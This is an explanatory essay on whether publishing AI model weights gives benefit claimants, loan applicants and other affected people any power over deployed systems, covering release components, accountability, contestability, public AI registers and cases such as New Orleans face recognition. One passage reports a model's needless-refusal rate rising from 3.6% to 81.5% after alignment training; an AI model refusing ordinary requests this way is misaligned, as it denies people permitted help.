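# Does publishing model weights give the people affected by AI systems any power over them?

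## What is published when a model's weights are released, and whom does its use affect?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how to calculate with those numbers, they determine the model's output for a given input. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the companies that publish weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, meaning that outsiders can send them requests through an online service but cannot download the weights.

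People publish weights for several reasons, and some believe that doing so makes AI accountable. But much AI use affects people who never chose it, such as a benefits claimant whose file a model scores or a patient whose consultation it transcribes. What these people gain from a release depends on how much the developer published and how much of the system that produced their result comes from the release.

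### From three weights to 2.8 trillion

Suppose a benefits office wants to find claims that contain mistakes, and gives every claim a score:

score = 2 × (house moves in the past two years) + 0.5 × (months since last contact) + 3 × (documents missing from the file)

The weights here are 2, 0.5 and 3. A claimant who has moved once, last spoke to the office six months ago and has two documents missing scores 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. A program can set the weights through training. The developer gives it old claims whose mistakes the office has already found, and it adjusts the three numbers until the scores separate the faulty claims from the sound ones as well as they can. The developer chooses the inputs and the form of the sum, which is the architecture. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, defines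 weights as numerical parameters that help determine the output a model gives for an input. The definition covers both this formula and the largest models.

A large neural network repeats the same kind of sum an enormous number of times. Each unit in the network computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are weights, b is one more learned number, and f is a simple fixed function (a common one replaces any negative total with zero). The result y then becomes an input to units in the next layer. Without f, all the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the network could do no more than the benefits formula does.

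Each weight in the formula is easy to interpret. The 3, for example, is how much a missing document lowers the score. A weight deep inside a network multiplies the output of other units and can't be interpreted this way on its own. Networks can also have a great many weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) and uses about 104 billion of them each time it runs, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their developers disclose, calls weights "the most inscrutable component".

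The output also differs. A language model such as Kimi gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and software builds an answer by choosing one fragment after another. Somebody has to write instructions for the model and decide how to use its answers before it can be used for benefits decisions.

### What a release contains

A file of weights cannot run on its own, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the program that splits text into fragments), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Developers can publish much more. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) divide a complete release into 17 components and rank releases in three classes, from "Open Model" through "Open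 Tooling" to "Open Science". The table groups the main components.

| Component | What an outsider can do with it | Lowest class that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, or train it further | Open Model |
| Architecture | Follow the calculation and put the weights to use | Open Model |
| Documentation | Read the developer's account of data, uses and limits | Open Model |
| Test results | Compare the model with others on the developer's figures | Open Model |
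| Inference code | Run the model the way the developer ran it | Open Tooling |
| Training code | Follow the training procedure | Open Tooling |
| Training data | Search for errors and gaps in the material the model learned from; retrain from scratch | Open Science |

If a developer releases a model's weights but withholds the training data, outsiders can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that they would need the training data to rebuild the model or change its architecture. It compares the weights to a cake, from which nobody can confidently recover all the ingredients. One of its examples is a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders without the data can only guess. Similarly, if a model scored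 one group of claimants too harshly, outsiders with the weights could demonstrate the pattern but not trace its origin.

Two releases from 2026 show how far apart "open" packages can lie. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, describes the architecture, reports several dozen test results and offers the weights and a code repository under the company's own licence. It offers no training data. Willison (2026) quotes the licence's main restriction: a business that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than 20 million US dollars in twelve months, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. White and colleagues treat the terms of a licence as a separate matter from the completeness of a release, and they refuse even the lowest class to a model whose licence restricts use. On that rule the clause alone would shut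 Kimi K3 out. (Moonshot, as Willison points out, says "open weight" and never "open source".)

Apertus 1.5 comes from a group of Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists as released the weights, copies of the weights saved at successive stages of training, the training datasets, the code for training and testing, and a charter of the principles that guided the model's behaviour. The group withholds the criteria for its manual safety tests, which it says could help malicious users. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total, and Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between these two categories, since the company releases much of their training data but not all of it,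 as Lambert notes.

Kimi is more typical. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents behind 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than ten. Of these, 23 gave the size of the training data, two gave its breakdown by language, and none provided the training code or enough information to replicate the data. The other 14 entries, which Islam and Zaman class as open-source or reproducible, averaged 16.07, partly because access to code and data helped decide which group an entry joined. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

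That definition is disputed. The Initiative, which has long maintained the standard for open-source software, accepts a detailed description of training data in place of the data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that Soofi S, a German and English model, meets the Initiative's definition even though its training data includes a commercially licensed text collection. The paper adds that stricter proposals for a European definition would require that anyone be free to redistribute all the training data. So a claimant who learns that an agency uses an "open-source model" still knows little about what she could inspect.

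### The model inside the system

Agencies and companies have good reason to build on published weights. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. But even a chatbot requires engineers to build a system around the model, as Nobel and colleagues observe, and a benefits decision requires more. The deployed system is everything that produces the result about a person: the model with any later training, the instructions, the input data, the threshold for action and the procedure staff follow.

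Take two invented towns that adopt the benefits formula with the same published weights. Both receive the claim that scored 11.

Town A stops payment on any claim that scores 10 or more, and Town B does so at 12 or more. A claimant who scores 11 therefore loses her money in A but keeps it in B. She could not have predicted this from the weights, because an official set each threshold, perhaps based on how many reviews the staff could manage in a week.

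Suppose both towns use a threshold of 10, and the claimant had in fact posted one of the two missing documents. Town B scans its letters the same day, so its file shows one document missing and the score drops to 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Town A has a month's backlog, so its computer does the arithmetic correctly but on an outdated file, and the score stays at 11.

Suppose instead that both towns are slow with the post, so both get 11 and flag the claim. They use the same weights, inputs and threshold, but they respond to the flag differently. Town A automatically suspends payment, and the claimant has to ask for it back and can't pay her rent. In Town B, a caseworker telephones first, hears about the letter and leaves the payment alone.

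If the towns replace the formula with a language model, their systems can also differ in their instructions and fine-tuning. Town A might tell the model to flag any claim that leaves room for doubt, while Town B might tell it to flag a claim only if two documents contradict each other. Fine-tuning can have large effects. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Apertus model for needless refusals at successive stages of training. It refused 3.6% of the requests after the first stage of instruction training and 81.5% after the later stages that aligned it with human preferences and the charter. Some of the test's requests deserve a refusal, so they make claims only about the trend, not the absolute rate. After release, others can train the model further to remove refusals altogether.

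Fine-tuning differs from the other layers because it changes the weights themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, and the company published the weights of both. A permissive licence does not require a town that trains a public model on its own old decisions to publish the result. If the town does not, anyone who downloads the original model gets different weights from the ones the town uses. More generally, NTIA says that a base model can be open while a consumer-facing system built from it is closed.

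For the claimant, such a system is hard to tell from a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines a closed model as one that takes in text, runs it through a hidden procedure (preparing the input, applying one or more models and processing the output) and returns text. An agency's system fits this definition unless the agency also publishes what it has added around the model. In one respect the claimant is worse off than an ordinary user of a closed chatbot, because she does not type the input herself.

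The published weights still matter. Both towns penalize a missing document by 3 points. If that penalty is too high, every agency that adopts the formula repeats the error, and one outsider with the published weights could expose it for all of them. How often outsiders expose such errors, and whether agencies then apply the findings to anyone's file, are empirical questions.

### Who can do what

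White and colleagues sort people into "producers", who train a model, and "consumers", who adopt, alter or use one. Consumers include end users, but the claimant, who has the most at stake in Town A, belongs to neither group. This omission is not a serious fault in a scheme meant to help people choose and reuse models.

Four roles describe the parties more fully. The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish it. The deployer, here the town, uses the model in a system that affects people. The user, here the caseworker, operates that system. The affected person is someone the system produces a result about, who neither built nor operates it. One organization can hold several roles. For example, a town that trains its own formula is both developer and deployer.

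| Role | With the published model | With the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can issue new versions; cannot recall copies | No control, unless it also hosts the model for the deployer |
| Deployer | Can download, modify and query it | Can modify it, query it and switch it off |
| User | Can download, modify and query it, like anyone else | Can query it, as far as the deployer allows |
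| Affected person | Can download, modify and query it, like anyone else | Has no built-in ability to do any of these things |

Releasing the weights mostly shifts abilities from the developer to the deployer. NTIA identifies three consequences: others can customise the model, the developer can no longer withdraw it or moderate its use, and whoever runs it need not share data with the developer. The last can help the claimant directly, because her file can stay on the town's own machines, but it also means the developer may never learn how the town uses the model.

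The middle column of the table somewhat overstates what the affected person can do. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes and takes considerable computing resources to run, according to Interconnected. Even if she had the hardware, she would be working on a copy, and changing or deleting it would not affect the town's version, which would still return 11. She could put her own case to the copy, but she wouldn't know whether Town A had trained its version further, what instructions it used, which documents it had on file or where it had set the cutoff.

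Which of these abilities, to download, modify, query or switch off, ever reaches her in the system that stopped her payment?

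## What would count as power over a deployed system?

The claimant in Town A has power over the town's system only if she, or someone acting for her, can bring about a change the town would not otherwise have made, such as a corrected score or an end to automatic suspensions. Many people who favour open models say that publication makes AI accountable. Accountability in the strict sense would give her that power, but in some looser senses the town could be accountable without ever paying her.

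### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on the institutions of the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to check against the facts. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the benefits case, the town is the actor, and the forum could be a court, an ombudsman, the elected council or a newspaper.

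Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Authorities now answer to citizens instead. But when a benefits office scores a claimant, she still has to account to the office for her house moves and paperwork, and the office judges her.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Bovens thinks it does, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and can still be very effective in getting people redress. Parliament may press a minister to act on an ombudsman's recommendation, and the minister may then press the agency. Consequences can also include bad publicity, or the body the actor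 answers to blocking or amending the actor's decision.

Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine what an institution makes public. Bovens calls freedom of information a very important prerequisite because it may give a forum the facts it needs.

Published weights give a forum part of what it needs. Anyone with the benefits formula knows that a missing document adds 3 points to the score, which is accurate information about part of the town's conduct. A court's expert can rerun the calculation instead of trusting the town's printout, and can work out what the score would have been with one fewer document. With a large language model, the expert would have to run a copy of the model to find this out.

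The formula contains no reason for the 3, so nobody has yet justified it. Only the town's staff can explain why the threshold is 10 or say who knew about the backlog of post. Publishing a file also does not oblige anyone to appear before a forum. Bovens does allow for informal and self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. A developer that promised to publish every version and answer its critics would take on such an obligation, but it was not the developer that stopped the claimant's payment.

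Several organisations may have had a part in stopping it: the developer, a contractor that trained the model further, and the office that set the threshold. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, blame its head, pick any member to blame, or judge each individual on what he or she did. Courts often hold the whole organisation liable because they then don't have to work out which official was responsible. This helps the claimant, who can treat the town as answerable for everything in its system, including the parts it bought. If the town blames its supplier, an expert can use the published weights to run the claimant's file through the original model and see whether the same error appears. If it doesn't, something added later probably caused it.

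Published weights help some forums more than others. Bovens divides forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. Social forums are interest groups, charities and other stakeholders. A court or regulator may be able to demand access to a closed model, but a campaign group usually can't, so it gains most from a public download. However, Bovens doubts that such groups are full forums, because they often lack the means to judge and sanction.

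### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 0.74. The bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.80, so it refuses her. Oversight, recourse and contestability are three different responses to this refusal.

Oversight is supervision of the bank's lending as a whole by a body with authority over the bank. A regulator might check whether the model underestimates one group of applicants, or whether 0.80 is a reasonable threshold. It can set rules in advance and examine decisions afterwards, so oversight is partly control and partly accountability, in Bovens's terms. Oversight might not help this applicant, because the regulator could order a new model from next year and leave her refusal in place.

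Recourse, in the technical sense, is a change she can make to her own situation that would alter the model's result. For example, she might pay off a credit card and apply again, and the model might then return 0.83. In law, the word refers to putting a wrong right.

Contestability is her ability to challenge the refusal as wrong or unjustified and have the bank reconsider it. She might show that the bank has recorded someone else's debt under her name.

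| | Oversight | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the refusal | No view needed; it is one decision among many | The bank was right | The bank was wrong |
| Who acts | A regulator, auditor or similar body | The applicant, by changing her finances | The applicant, by bringing evidence |
| Who has to change | The bank | The applicant | The bank |
| Best outcome for her | Perhaps none | A loan after she has changed | A loan on the facts as they already were |

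Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, build a formal account on the contrast between recourse and contestability. They separate three decisions, where 1 means that the bank lends and 0 that it refuses:

- what the outcome would justify: d* = 1 if she would in fact repay
- what the true facts would justify: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ
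- what the bank does: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts about her on the points the bank considers, and p(x) for the real probability that someone with those facts repays. The bank has only x̃, the facts in its file, and p̂, the model's estimate. The threshold τ, here 0.80, reflects how much risk the bank accepts. She has grounds to contest the refusal if the bank's decision differs from either of the other two. Nobody can observe at the time whether she would have repaid, so she needs other evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds.

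One is a wrong entry in the file. If the model returns 0.86 once the namesake's debt is removed, then under its own rule the bank should lend. To show this, she needs to see her data and try corrected values in the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

Another is disagreement among equally good models. A bank that trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose it repeats the training ten times, changing only these choices, and six of the models approve the applicant while four refuse her. If she deserves the loan, four of the ten are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, six are. Either way, a model trained this way has at least an estimated 40% chance of being wrong about her. This reasoning depends on her data being correct and on the bank having no good reason to prefer the model it happened to pick.

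The remaining kind is evidence that the model did not use. She may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, and the model may have no input for future employment. Somebody at the bank then has to look at the contract and decide how much it matters.

Published weights could replace the bank's permission for what-if access, provided that the bank runs the published model unchanged and she knows the threshold. They also weaken one of the objections that Freiesleben and colleagues expect from businesses, that access could expose proprietary information, because the model is already public. But she still needs the bank's copy of her data. To count disagreement among models, she needs more than one set of weights, so she also needs the training data and procedure, which open-weight releases seldom include in full. Published weights would not help her with the job contract.

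Published weights do make it easy to gather plenty of evidence that a model makes errors. Anyone who has them can run standard explanation methods such as LIME, which approximates the model around one case with a simple weighted sum. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would raise a loan applicant's chances of approval. That looks like a mistake, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict with a sound intuition does reveal an error in the model. However, the error may be in how the model treats a slightly different applicant. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the bank can admit that the result is odd and still refuse her the loan.

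This account works best when the bank wants to lend to everyone who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that interests often conflict, and leave open who should then provide the evidence and who should mediate. They also set aside challenges to the bank's principles. An applicant who thinks 0.80 is too strict, or that the model discriminates, therefore needs other arguments and, in practice, may need a regulator.

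Institutions asked to provide contestability have not agreed on what it involves. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which called for people to have an efficient way to challenge the use or output of an algorithm that affects them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on the subject. Some treated contestability as an end in itself, and a couple of these called it a democratic right. Others saw it as a means to fairness or accountability. Microsoft wanted the principle to cover the whole AI system because it considered "the algorithm" too narrow, and other submissions asked that the grounds for a challenge include training data and the role of human staff.

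Many submissions also wanted the principle to have legal force. The Law Council of Australia argued that proper contestability requires enforceability. Numerous others said a challenge should be able to lead to redress, such as a new decision or compensation. KPMG's Future AI Forum warned against leaving the whole burden to victims, and several submissions pointed out that one person can rarely detect discrimination from her own case. Most of these views came from academics and businesses. Lyons and colleagues caution that the people most likely to be harmed by algorithmic decisions had little voice in the consultation, so the study is better evidence of what institutions thought challengers would need than of what challengers want.

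### From publication to correction

The argument that openness leads to accountability has four steps: publication allows inspection, inspection finds faults, known faults bring pressure, and pressure brings correction. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) give one of the fuller defences in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, a report from the think tank New America, although they do not set it out in these steps. They argue that openness helps outsiders understand how biases enter a model and helps keep developers accountable for their choices. By their account, the NTIA report similarly lists third-party audits among the benefits of open models and recommends that the US government not restrict the wide availability of weights for now.

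Publication has its most direct effect on inspection. A company that offers a closed model can limit what outside testers examine and which attacks they try. Researchers with the weights, training data and code can run whatever tests they like on their own machines, and an independent body can formally vet the model.

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) object in *Open (For Business)* that "open" covers widely different offerings and that only a handful of AI systems are open to the fullest degree. A later version appeared in Nature as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Ananny and Crawford's objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) would apply even to complete releases. They argue that an algorithmic system consists of people, institutions and practices as well as code and data, and that anyone who wants to hold it accountable has to examine all of these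 together. They add that systems change, so even the full code and training data give only a snapshot.

Trivedi and Meysenburg largely accept this. They quote Benjamin Brooks of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who calls a model one component of a system and says that its risks depend partly on human oversight and "the possibility of correction and redress". They therefore want openness to include information about who makes technical decisions and how. This proposal answers much of the objection, but it calls for much fuller openness than a typical release of weights provides.

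The claim that inspection finds faults assumes that people who can see a system can also understand it. Ananny and Crawford recall that Google's photo application labelled some Black people as gorillas, and that engineers with total access to such systems could not say exactly where the problem arose. They also argue that transparency puts a heavy burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom?* (2019) states a similar condition in its subtitle, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

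But a tester can find a fault without knowing its cause. Ananny and Crawford themselves cite a study by Datta and colleagues, which showed that men were more likely than women to see advertisements for highly paid jobs when they searched on Google. The researchers found this pattern even though they judged Google's transparency tools opaque. With the weights, a tester can run as many comparisons as the hardware allows, without the developer's consent. Skilled people who take the time can therefore find faults, perhaps from outputs alone, but nothing ensures that they will test a model on benefits claims.

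Ananny and Crawford doubt that publishing a serious fault always puts pressure on the institution responsible, because shame works only on institutions that are vulnerable to exposure. They point to data brokers, which trade in personal information and had so far withstood calls for transparency. If a bad practice continues after everyone knows about it, people may grow more cynical. Widder and colleagues suggest that publication can even relieve pressure. They find that powerful companies use marketing about openness, and investment in partly open systems, to strengthen their position as interest in regulation grows.

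Bovens also provides some evidence on the other side. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens reports little evidence that many parents acted on them, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Publishing information can therefore create pressure even when few people use it. But this comparison makes open weights look more effective than they are. An inspection report names a school and judges it, and parents can compare that school with similar ones nearby. A file of weights does not identify the agencies that use the model, so a fault in it will embarrass the developer long before Town A.

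Pressure also has to reach someone who can correct the fault. Ananny and Crawford, drawing on earlier work on transparency, warn that visibility may achieve little if no system can process the information and use it to create change. With open models, several organisations share the work, and Town A may not know that the developer has released a better version.

Defenders can reply that open weights free a town from depending on the supplier for repairs. Trivedi and Meysenburg expect open models to repeat the history of open-source software, where people outside the original project can examine and modify the code. A town with the weights can likewise repair a model itself or hire someone to do it, whereas a town with a closed model can only complain or leave if the supplier refuses to fix it. This is a real advantage to the town, but it helps the people the town serves only if the town is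 willing to make the repair. Even a prompt repair changes only future scores unless somebody also reopens the old files. The claimant could read that the formula now penalizes missing documents less and still be owed three months' money.

Trivedi and Meysenburg concede that openness alone cannot democratise AI and that open code, weights and training data will not fully explain a model's decisions. Widder and colleagues accept that the most open systems allow some forms of auditing and oversight. The two camps disagree mainly about emphasis and about who benefits from the word "open". Each side can apply the word to a file, to what people may do with it, or to what it achieves.

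### Properties, actions and effects

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) distinguish three ways of framing openness. It can mean properties of a system and its release, such as whether the weights are available and on what licence. It can also mean the actions that the release permits, such as using or modifying the system, or desired effects, such as transparency or autonomy. The checklist of components from White and colleagues covers properties. The Open Source Initiative defines openness by actions, requiring that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Claims that open models are accountable concern effects.

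*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) uses the distinction to define a "failure of openness". This occurs when a release has the expected properties but people cannot take the expected actions, or when they can take those actions but the desired effects do not follow. The paper's simplest example is a model whose licence lets anyone modify it but which is so large that most people lack the computing power to do so.

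Paris and Rismani also imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a dialect spoken by a minority community. It publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a permissive licence, hoping to give the community more control over its technology. The release could fail to do this in several ways. People may not know what "open source" means, or that they can download the model at all. Restrictive rules on digital infrastructure may stand in the way. The organisation may have trained the model on data that belongs to someone else, who then closes later versions. Local institutions might adapt the model successfully but then lack the staff to maintain it. Paris and Rismani draw on safety engineering to argue that openness depends on the whole setting of a release and can decay over time. The case is fictional, so it shows how such failures can happen but not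 how often they do.

The organisation at least expected the dialect speakers to use its model. Paris and Rismani ask who will reuse a system, for what purposes and under what conditions, but the benefits claimant will not reuse anything. Even if the town downloaded the formula, studied it, modified it and shared the result, completing every action on the Open Source Initiative's list, she would be no better placed to get her payment back. To judge openness by its effects on her, one has to follow a different set of actions, from the decision to its correction.

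### Seven steps to a remedy

Lyons and colleagues found the outline of such a sequence in the Australian submissions. A person has to know that someone has made a decision about her and that she can challenge it. She needs an explanation to judge whether to challenge it. She then needs a way to get the decision reviewed, and the review has to produce an outcome. The submissions gave little detail about how a person would get a review and did not deal specifically with published models. Adding the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues require and the forum that Bovens requires makes seven steps.

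1. Learn that the deployer used a model. Without this, the affected person has no reason to look for weights.
2. Learn which model it was. The name alone may not be enough, because the deployer may run an older version or may have trained the model further.
3. Obtain her own inputs. These include what she submitted, what the deployer added from other records, and any instructions that accompanied them.
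4. Reproduce the result. If a copy of the model gives a different answer on the same inputs, it may not match the one the deployer runs, or some other part of the system may account for the difference.
5. Show a fault. She needs evidence that the result about her was wrong or unjustified, or that the system treats a group of people badly and that she belongs to it.
6. Reach a forum. Somebody with the authority to question the deployer has to take up the case.
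7. Obtain a remedy. This means a corrected decision, compensation, or an end to the practice that caused the harm.

A claimant need not take every step herself. Several Australian submissions supported letting lawyers, advocacy groups or a whole class of people bring a challenge. The order of the steps can also vary. A court might accept a complaint first and then force the deployer to disclose the model, or an outside researcher might find a fault in a public model before any claimant knows that her town uses it. An ombudsman could also restore a payment because a letter was lost, without anyone reproducing a score.

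Reaching a forum can be hard even when a formal route exists. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about the moderation of their posts and accounts. Of these, 230 had appealed, and many had trouble doing so. Often the platform had not explained how to start an appeal. Other users complained that the platform never responded, and some platforms had no review process.

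Showing that published weights helped at any step requires comparing the case with the same system built on a closed model. If a town must tell claimants that it uses AI, they learn this because of the rule, whether or not the weights are public. But if an outsider exposes a fault by running millions of tests that the developer of a closed model would have blocked, publication deserves at least part of the credit.

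Suppose the claimant in Town A, whose document was sitting in the unopened post, learns from the town which formula it uses, what it has on file and where the threshold lies. She can then use the published weights to calculate her correct score and show that it falls below the threshold, which proves that she lost the payment because of the delay in the post. But the town's staff could do the same calculation in a few seconds, so she gains from publication only if they refuse, and then she needs a forum that can make the town act on her figure.

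## Can a person find out which model judged them?

The claimant in Town A could recompute her score because the town told her which formula it used. Many people first have to learn that a model played a part in the decision, then which model it was, and then whether the deployer's copy matches the one the developer published.

### Unannounced alerts in New Orleans

The Washington Post revealed in *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) that New Orleans police had secretly relied on live face recognition for two years. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list and sends an alert when it finds a likely match. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, but police left most uses out of their reports, according to *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition yet*, a news summary of the investigation. *New Orleans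 Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) adds that police did not tell the people they arrested that it had been used. A defendant who read the police report would usually have had no reason to ask about a false match.

A 2022 city law allowed police to use face recognition only for certain violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee the searches. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* explains that the law was written for searches by police, but these alerts came from Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. In December 2025, NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported that about 200 of the network's roughly 5,000 cameras could recognise faces. Its lists held about 250 people, some wanted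 by government agencies and others whom Lagarde was tracking on his own initiative.

The police superintendent paused the arrangement in April 2025. Emails that a privacy researcher obtained through public records requests show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde that November. The researcher complained, and the department dismissed the complaint, saying that sending a photograph was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which criticizes the technology, presumes that the practice continues, though the latest emails are from November.

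Residents can use records requests to get information from the police but not from Project NOLA, which is private. Volunteers have mapped its cameras, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, so a resident can find out where they might film her. But neither the map nor NPR's report names the software that matches the faces. A council member's proposal for reporting requirements did not advance. In New York, too, police adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require (Aronczyk, 2026, *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*).

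### What the registers record

Where no law requires deployers to notify people, a public register of the AI systems a government uses may be the only official source of information. One such register, the US federal inventory, grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Each entry describes a use of AI, such as screening job applications, rather than a particular decision, so an applicant who finds the entry still has to guess whether the system processed her application.

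The 2024 questionnaire for the inventory included a question about whether agencies notified people affected by systems that bore on rights or safety. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, lists all the questions for the following year and does not include this one. The 2025 inventory therefore cannot show how often agencies notify people.

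It does not ask for the model or its version either. Agencies give the vendor's name, if there is one, and choose a category such as "generative AI" or "classical machine learning". If the code is open source, they add a link to it. Some agencies may name the model in a free-text answer, but a benefits office that ran Kimi K3 on its own machines could answer every question correctly without mentioning Kimi. Open weights can make a model harder to identify, because an agency that downloads them and builds the system itself may have no vendor to name, while one that buys access to a closed model does.

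Entries also change from year to year. The 2024 entry for the Department of Veterans Affairs' Care Assessment Needs Score described the patient data the model used and listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among its inputs. The 2025 entry left those answers blank. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Agencies have to answer questions about appeals only for high-impact systems. The inventory has no lasting identifiers, so Das and colleagues had to match entries across years by comparing titles and descriptions.

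Other countries' registers differ widely. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) reports that Canada's register covers 409 systems in 42 federal departments and agencies and includes vendor information. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, but only the American one had a field about appeals. The 23 fields in the comparison include the type of technology and the availability of source code, but not the model's name or version. Das and Guha left out fields that appear in only one register, so some governments may record more.

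### Llama 2 and the resignation emails

In January 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government team led by Elon Musk, sent federal workers an email headed "Fork in the Road". Anyone who wanted to leave could reply "resign". WIRED later reported that DOGE had analysed the replies with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. According to Mezha's summary of the WIRED story, *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, DOGE ran the model locally and sent no data over the internet.

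No outside company needed to know what DOGE was doing, and the workers learned about the model from the press.

Federal workers learned less about a later email, which mattered more for their jobs and told them to list what they had accomplished in the past week. Three sources told NBC Bay Area that a language model would help determine whose work was essential (*DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*). Workers worried about this, but the technology site ITC.ua reported that there was no evidence Llama 2 had processed the new replies. The workers therefore had no reliable way to identify any model that was used.

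The register might not have helped. OPM, the federal personnel office where DOGE was working, says it adds an AI use to its inventory once the use reaches the pilot phase. But OMB lets agencies report some common uses collectively unless they are high-impact, and its list of these includes "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails". A worker could read a collective entry without realising that it covered her reply.

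Even the name "Llama 2" doesn't identify a single model, because Meta published it in three sizes, each with and without training for chat. To test how the model would treat her reply, a worker would need to know which version DOGE ran and what instructions DOGE gave it.

### Checking the name

Suppose Town A replaces its formula with a language model and announces that it runs Kimi K3 unchanged. Outsiders could check the claim in several ways.

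| Check | What a match proves | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file examined is identical to the published one | The deployer, who has to let someone read the file |
| Fingerprint | The answers resemble this model's more than those of other known models | Nobody, if outsiders can send their own questions |
| Comparison of outputs | The test found no difference on the chosen questions | Nobody, if outsiders can send their own questions |
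| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the stated software and weights | The deployer; the chip's maker has to vouch for the chip |
| Proof of inference | Specified weights turned this input into this output | The deployer, for every result |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. Anyone can compute the hash of the published weights, and an inspector at the town hall can compute the hash of the town's file. If the hashes match, the files are the same, though the benefits system might still be using some other file. If they differ, the town's file may still come from the published model, because many deployers quantize the weights, storing them with fewer digits to save memory, and this produces a different file.

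Fingerprinting identifies a model from its answers, without access to its weights file. One method, LLMmap, sends a few carefully chosen questions and classifies the model by its answers. Another, KBF, looks for wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly at the edge of its knowledge. These methods are good at recognising a model's family, but as *CertClaim* (2026) points out, a modified version of a model may still resemble the original more than any other model. If the town had trained Kimi K3 further on the town's own past decisions, fingerprinting could still identify the result as Kimi K3.

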